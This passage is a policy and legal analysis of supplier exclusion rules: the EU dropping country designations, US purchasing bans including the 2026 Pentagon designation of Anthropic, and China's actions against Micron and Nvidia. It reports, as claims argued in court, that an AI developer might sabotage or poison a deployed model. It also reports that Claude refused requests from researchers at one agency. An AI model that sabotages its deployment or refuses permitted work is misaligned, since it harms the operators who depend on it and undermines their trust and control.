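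The doubts about competence are probably a more serious objection to the Commission's discretion than to an EU rule itself. A committee of national officials would vote on each country designation, but under the EU's standard procedure a handful of opponents couldn't block one, so the Commission could designate a member state's main trading partner over that state's objection.

Governments therefore asked for more control. When ministers debated the proposal in June, Spain insisted that member states help define supply-chain risks, and Portugal wanted them to keep "a central role", according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. Estonia, which was defending its restrictions on Huawei equipment in court, wanted member states to have a consistent role in identifying countries of concern. By July, many governments wanted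 a greater say over supplier decisions, country designations and emergency measures, Tar (2026) reported in *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control*, citing a document she had seen.

### Governments drop the country list

In the last week of November, governments agreed to remove country designation, according to Politico. Its report, summarised in TechCentral.ie's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, gives fear of economic retaliation from Beijing as the reason. The Council doesn't seem to have published a text confirming the decision, and Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reported it only as something governments were said to have done.

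China had called the provision "blatant protectionism" and threatened "necessary measures". In comments on the bill, the Netherlands had urged the EU to consider the risk of retaliation, according to the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΕΕ* (2026). The Dutch had recent experience of such retaliation. In autumn 2025, soon after their government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in Nijmegen, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese operations, and European carmakers warned of shortages. The EU had also just agreed with China to limit the inflow of Chinese electric cars, and a designation could have put that agreement at risk.

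Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal member of the European Parliament working on the law, called the decision completely unacceptable. He argued that an EU that won't even name its high-risk adversaries could become geopolitically irrelevant, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն հրաժարվում է Չինաստանին կիբերսպառնալիք անվանելուց* (2026), an Armenian account of the report. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU called the decision a "constructive step".

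Groothuis has a point about deterrence, because China learned that a threat could get a clause removed before the EU had used it. But the governments kept the power to ban or remove an individual company's equipment, and Huawei remains an obvious candidate. EU risk assessments of each sector would still examine risks from foreign states. Officials could therefore say much the same about Chinese law in an assessment as they would have in a designation, with less diplomatic damage.

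The final text must still go through the legislative procedure, as *Страны ЕС отказались от идеи объявлять целые государства киберугрозой* (2026) points out, so some headlines went too far in announcing that the EU had abandoned the measure. Parliament, where the Green member Markéta Gregorová leads the work, doesn't seem to have adopted its position yet and could try to restore the clause in negotiations with the governments.

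The change would also affect the EU's next budget. The Commission's proposals for 2028 to 2034 exclude high-risk suppliers from EU funds and rely on CSA2 to identify them. Without designated countries, officials awarding money for a supercomputer would need a list of named companies, and a supplier that nobody had assessed could still receive funding.

### Listing countries or listing companies

Once a country is on a list, adding suppliers is quick because the authority mainly has to establish who controls them. If 12 Chinese companies made parts for data centres, the Commission would need one finding about China and 12 ownership checks. If it had to list companies individually, it would need 12 findings, each with a chance for the company to respond. If it could complete four findings a year, the last company would stay off the list for three years.

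But the country decision can take longer than all the others combined. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος quotes Tom De Cordier, a partner at the law firm CMS, who finds it hard to imagine a more political decision than calling a foreign state a structural security threat. A company listing can go ahead while governments still disagree about China as a whole.

Listing a company requires more specific evidence. The authority could still rely on Chinese intelligence law, but it should add facts about the company, such as who appoints its managers, whether it has remote access to its products and how it has responded to official demands. Such evidence comes closer to meeting Advocate General Ćapeta's test in the Estonian Huawei case, although neither kind of list would meet it without an assessment of the particular equipment and its use.

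A company can escape a list of names more easily than a country rule. A listed switch maker could move its product line to a new subsidiary, or license the design to an unlisted firm that sells it under another brand. A country rule would catch the subsidiary if the same people controlled it, but might miss the licensee. Partial sales are a problem for both rules. If the switch maker sold 60 per cent of its European business to a Singapore fund but kept the only team able to write updates, it would no longer have a majority, yet it could still disable the switches. A good company list would cover affiliates and successors, and would count the ability to write updates as a form of control.

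Listing companies reduces the risk of retaliation but doesn't eliminate it. After Sweden excluded Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks in 2020, without designating China, the Swedish firm Ericsson's share of a large China Mobile order fell from about 11 per cent to about 2 per cent. That response hit one exporter, however, whereas a formal EU judgment on the whole Chinese state could have provoked measures against many industries. The governments' choice therefore seems sensible if they go on to list companies. If fear of retaliation also makes them hesitate over each company, they will have given up the faster method for little gain.

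A named company can usually challenge its listing in court, and EU judges have repeatedly annulled sanctions on individuals and firms for insufficient evidence. A supplier may find it harder to overturn a country designation, because judges tend to give political institutions wide discretion over foreign policy. But it could argue that treating every Chinese company alike is disproportionate. The Commission's best answer to that argument would be a workable exemption. The greater risk with company lists is that dozens of suppliers sue at once and take up the time of the Commission's small staff.

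## Government purchasing bans in the United States and China

A government can keep a supplier out of its own systems without banning it from the market by refusing to buy from it, which usually needs less legal justification than an order to a private company. Purchasing bans still affect the private sector, because companies will drop a banned supplier to keep their public contracts. The United States has three main powers of this kind. In 2026 it used two of them against the American AI developer Anthropic, after a dispute over what the military could do with the company's models. China has a published review procedure and, according to press reports, also gives companies unpublished instructions.

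### Three American powers

Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 names five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, the radio maker Hytera, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Since August 2019, it has barred federal agencies from buying the telecoms and video equipment it covers. Since August 2020, it has also barred them from contracting with any company that uses such equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to the company's federal work. A cloud provider that ran its office in Brazil on Huawei routers could therefore lose a contract with NASA. The Covered List, by contrast, mainly restricts subsidised purchases by telecoms carriers and approvals of new equipment.

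Congress imposed the ban itself, so nobody had to notify Huawei or hear its reply. Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal judge in Texas rejected the claim in February 2020, largely because Congress may decide how to spend federal money.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives suppliers more protection. A council of agencies can recommend an exclusion order, which the Homeland Security Secretary, the Defense Secretary or the Director of National Intelligence then issues for the agencies they cover. An agency head can also act alone on that agency's purchases (41 U.S.C. § 4713). Either way, the supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to reply, but an agency head can postpone these steps if national security is urgently at stake. The supplier can then petition the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit within 60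 days of the notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

The first public order under the council's procedure came in September 2025, nearly seven years after the Act. It excluded Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software, from the intelligence agencies' contracts. The government doesn't seem to have published its evidence.

The Defense Department has its own power under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress wrote in 2010 because it was concerned about foreign components. The power covers only national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work or commanding forces. To use it, the Secretary must find a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The Secretary must also determine in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available,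 and tell congressional committees which ones the department considered.

| | Section 889 | FASCSA | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Congress; the Defense Secretary can add firms linked to the Chinese government | One of three officials, on a council's recommendation, or an agency head alone | The Defense Secretary |
| Reach | Agencies' purchases and contractors' own use | Products in agency systems and contracts | National security systems |
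| Notice and reply | None | Normally 30 days, unless urgent | The statute requires none beforehand |
| Less intrusive measures | No need to consider them | The official must consider them | The Secretary must consider them and explain to Congress |
| Review | A constitutional challenge to the statute | The D.C. Circuit | A suit in an ordinary federal court |

### The dispute over Claude

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had few complaints about Anthropic until early 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The department gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude was authorised for FedRAMP High work in June 2025.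 A month later, Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation would imply that Claude is a danger, while compelling Anthropic to supply it would imply that it is essential.

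Events then moved quickly:

- 27 February: President Trump posts that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth posts that no military contractor may do any business with the company.
- 3 March: Hegseth signs formal determinations under both § 3252 and FASCSA. Anthropic receives notice the next day.
- 5 March: the department's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.
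- 9 March: Anthropic challenges the § 3252 designation in San Francisco and the FASCSA one in Washington.
- 26 March: Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocks the posts and the § 3252 designation.
- 8 April: the D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considers the case.

In the April order, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

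### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government's written case was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had also been negotiating the contract. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company.

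The government later abandoned much of this. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. But the department and its contractors test each new model, and the department decides when to install it. Lin found that many other software suppliers could sabotage an update just as easily. The only difference was that the department no longer trusted Anthropic, mainly because the company had criticised it in public.

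She concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a hearing and misapplied § 3252. The department had also skipped safeguards. Its record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, and its own rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, not to Michael.

The government's conduct also suggested that it didn't see Anthropic as a saboteur. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to the company about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities. A government can want a supplier's product and still worry about its reliability, but the US government offered no evidence to explain the contradiction.

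### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. FASCSA's definition covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, add malicious functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's operation by training it to refuse certain uses, so manipulation was a "certainty", not just a risk. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that FASCSA doesn't require bad ones.

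The two courts also drew different conclusions from much the same events. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would violate its terms. In Lin's account, the researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the commercial model rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned an operation in a conversation with a contractor, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection.

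The standard of review partly explains the ruling. Steptoe reports that the majority asked only whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because of national security. The majority also attributed Anthropic's exclusion to the failed negotiations and found no causal link to the company's public advocacy. It accepted that the department had skipped mandatory steps before the exclusion but treated this as harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

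Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent. She had told the lawyers in May, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

### Whether Anthropic fits the definitions

| | § 3252 | FASCSA | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An adversary | Any person | An American company with a top-secret facility clearance |
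| What they may do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate | Set public limits on use, train the model to refuse some requests, supply new versions |
| Result | A national security system works less well or leaks information | The supplier or someone else spies on, blocks or manipulates the product's use | The department can't count on Claude for two kinds of task |

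The designation under § 3252 clearly doesn't meet the statute's definition. A company that openly states its conditions and offers to help its customer move to a competitor isn't behaving like a saboteur. The department could have met the definition with evidence that Anthropic planned to tamper with a model, but it had none.

FASCSA is a closer case. "Any person" plainly includes an American company, and someone can extract data without meaning harm, so not every act on the list has to be malicious. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, which suggests that it refers to similar interference. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe different threats.

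The majority's reading is also too broad. Every AI developer trains its models to do some things and refuse others, so the models that replace Claude would meet the definition too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider would meet it by warning a customer that it will cut off service for nonpayment. If nearly every supplier fits the definition, the only real limits are the requirements of necessity, notice and less intrusive measures, and the majority was lenient on all three.

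On the majority's reasoning, a cloud provider that forbids mass surveillance and keeps the power to enforce the ban looks like a greater supply-chain risk than Anthropic. Anthropic's restrictions on military use were purely contractual, and the company couldn't see the department's prompts or switch off an installed model. Cloud providers can often switch off their services, as Microsoft did to Unit 8200. A provider with defence contracts might respond to the ruling by weakening its terms.

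### The argument for "all lawful uses"

The government argues that Congress and the courts set the limits on military action, and that a company shouldn't add its own. A missile manufacturer doesn't choose the targets. Officers also need to know before an operation that their tools will work, and lives could depend on whether a model refuses an order. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had suggested the department could call the company to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander would have good reason to reject that arrangement.

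Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mostly technical, because it didn't think Claude was reliable enough to make lethal decisions. The department would be unwise to ignore that objection, which resembles an engine maker's refusal to certify an engine above a certain temperature. The objection to mass surveillance was more political. Amodei argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A government can fairly reply that changing the law is Congress's job.

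But that reply only justifies buying from someone else, which both sides agreed the department could do. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers that didn't impose such conditions. Anyone defending an exclusion has to show that it achieves something an ordinary refusal to buy can't.

The government's best answer is that the department might buy targeting software from one company without knowing that Claude runs inside it, and discover the restriction during an operation. Michael made a similar argument on CNBC in November, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He claimed that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development, so the weapons makers in the department's supply chain couldn't use Claude. But RedState, which supports the D.C. Circuit's decision, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed.

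The worry about hidden restrictions is reasonable, but a milder rule would address it. The department could require contractors to disclose any component whose supplier limits its use, and reject components that don't suit the task. This rule would apply equally to every supplier, whatever the company says publicly. Michael's memorandum didn't mention subcontractors as a reason for the designation, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why ordinary procurement rules would be inadequate.

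### Cloud firms with defence contracts

Hegseth's post of 27 February threatened Anthropic's access to computing power as well as its sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are defence contractors, and Anthropic rents most of its hardware from companies like them. Read literally, the post's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would have stopped them from renting accelerators to it. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the post, but never withdrew it.

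The table covers four kinds of dealings that a hypothetical cloud firm with a defence contract might have with Anthropic. It compares the two statutes with Hegseth's post and with an imaginary version of Section 889 that named Claude.

| The firm's activity | Rule like Section 889 | § 3252 | FASCSA | Hegseth's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs Claude in a system that plans military operations | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
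| Uses Claude to write payroll software for the army | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Uses Claude in its own personnel department | Forbidden if it is an essential part of a system | Allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Rents accelerators to Anthropic | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

A payroll system isn't a national security system, so 10 U.S.C. § 3252 doesn't cover it, but the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) also covers ordinary information technology. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises assessing administrative uses case by case, because the standard contract clauses concern work done "as part of the performance of the contract". According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer directs them to in writing.

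Many companies reacted before the legal scope of the measures was clear. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which isn't part of the military. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The government didn't rebut these estimates.

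### The position in December 2026

A permanent injunction still blocks the § 3252 designation, but the FASCSA designation remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat complying with it as a current obligation. Mondaq gives 30 September as the department's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). This is hard to accept because the ruling could apply to any software supplier. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed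 panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). But three cases are a small sample, and courts reject most such petitions. The full court doesn't seem to have decided by early December.

### China's cybersecurity review and Micron

China's published procedure applies to operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as energy, finance and telecoms networks. Under the Cybersecurity Review Measures, last revised in 2022, these operators must ask for a review before buying products that may affect national security. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the review office with a dozen other authorities and can start a review itself.

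The review criteria include the risk that someone could use the product to control or disrupt infrastructure, the supplier's compliance with Chinese law, and the risk of supply interruptions for political, diplomatic or trade reasons. An American chip could therefore fail the review without any technical flaw, because the US government might stop its export. An operator that uses a product without a required review, or after it fails one, faces a fine of one to ten times the purchase price.

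The Cyberspace Administration of China opened a review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023. Seven weeks later it announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It did not describe the problems or publish any test results. Micron told investors in June that the decision put a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue at risk.

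The decision came seven months after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Memory chips are also a convenient target, because Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea sell similar ones. None of this proves that the security finding was false. But a regulator that had found a dangerous flaw would normally want operators to remove the chips they already had, and the announcement mentioned only new purchases. In October 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because its business there had never recovered.

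### Nvidia and the alleged backdoors

On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier US export limits. It asked the company to explain possible "backdoors", meaning hidden ways to control a chip, and to submit documents. In its published notice, the CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature.

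Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the CAC doesn't seem to have published any finding since. The CAC's suspicion had some basis, because the Chip Security Act was already before Congress and the White House had recommended exploring location checks eight days before the summons. A location check alone can't switch off a chip, but a Chinese operator couldn't easily verify that Nvidia had added nothing else. American plans to verify the location of chips gave Chinese officials a reason, or at least an excuse, to reject the chips.

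### Foreign accelerators in state-funded data centres

In November 2025 Reuters reported, again from unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. Reuters couldn't establish whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in some provinces.

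A site 25 per cent complete would have to remove its Nvidia chips, while one at 35 per cent might keep them. The reports don't explain how officials measure completion. It could mean money spent, floor space built or machines installed, so a site with a finished building but empty racks could fall on either side of the threshold. Basing the rule on completion is sensible, because changing suppliers costs less before engineers have built the network and software around one type of chip.

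Policy towards private companies has been less consistent. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In January 2026, after Washington conditionally allowed sales of the more powerful H200, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers were blocking it. Later that month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved several hundred thousand H200s for a few large companies. These reports don't suggest that officials relaxed the rule for state-funded sites.

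| Measure | What is known officially |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Review Measures | Full text published |
| Micron decision, 2023 | Short notice published, without evidence |
| Nvidia summons, 2025 | Short notice published; no finding announced |
| Limits on private purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D and H200 | Press reports from unnamed sources |
| Ban on foreign accelerators in state-funded data centres | Press reports from unnamed sources |

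If the reports are right, China is removing foreign accelerators from public projects while its largest companies continue to rent them abroad. This makes sense as industrial policy, because state-funded sites become guaranteed customers for Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, and private developers can still train on Nvidia's chips. It also has some security value, since a foreign government couldn't cut off these sites' supply of replacement chips.

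### How the two systems compare

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Statutory definitions, one of which an appeals court has read very broadly | A published list of broad factors; none published for the data-centre guidance |
| Reasons given | Anthropic saw the government's full record, but only after it sued | A few sentences about Micron |
| Appeal | Federal courts, with opposite results under two statutes | The review measures provide no appeal to a court; a supplier can complain about biased reviewers |
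| Use for other purposes | Lin found retaliation; the D.C. Circuit didn't | Timing suggests trade retaliation and support for Chinese chips, but no court has examined the motive |

The American system is better than China's at exposing a weak case for a ban. Anthropic made the government produce its memorandum and emails, which the public can compare with Hegseth's posts. No comparable record exists for Micron, so outsiders have to guess at China's motives from dates and market shares. But the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule, and the FASCSA designation was in force throughout.

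The two governments' purchasing bans are also more alike in practice than in written law. Several American agencies cut off Claude within hours of the president's post, before anyone had signed a determination. State Department staff received a message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Chinese companies reportedly respond to unpublished guidance in much the same way. A purchasing ban can work with very little formal law if buyers depend on the government that wants it, and a later judgment can't easily bring back customers who have already moved to a competitor.

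Courts in both countries usually defer to officials on national security, so a government's behaviour is often better evidence of its motive than its explanation. If officials believe a product is dangerous, they should want it out of their most sensitive systems first, and they shouldn't offer to lift the ban in return for something unrelated to the danger. The American government kept using Claude and negotiating for more of it after the designation. The Chinese government warned of backdoors in Nvidia's chips, then reportedly let its largest technology companies buy faster ones.
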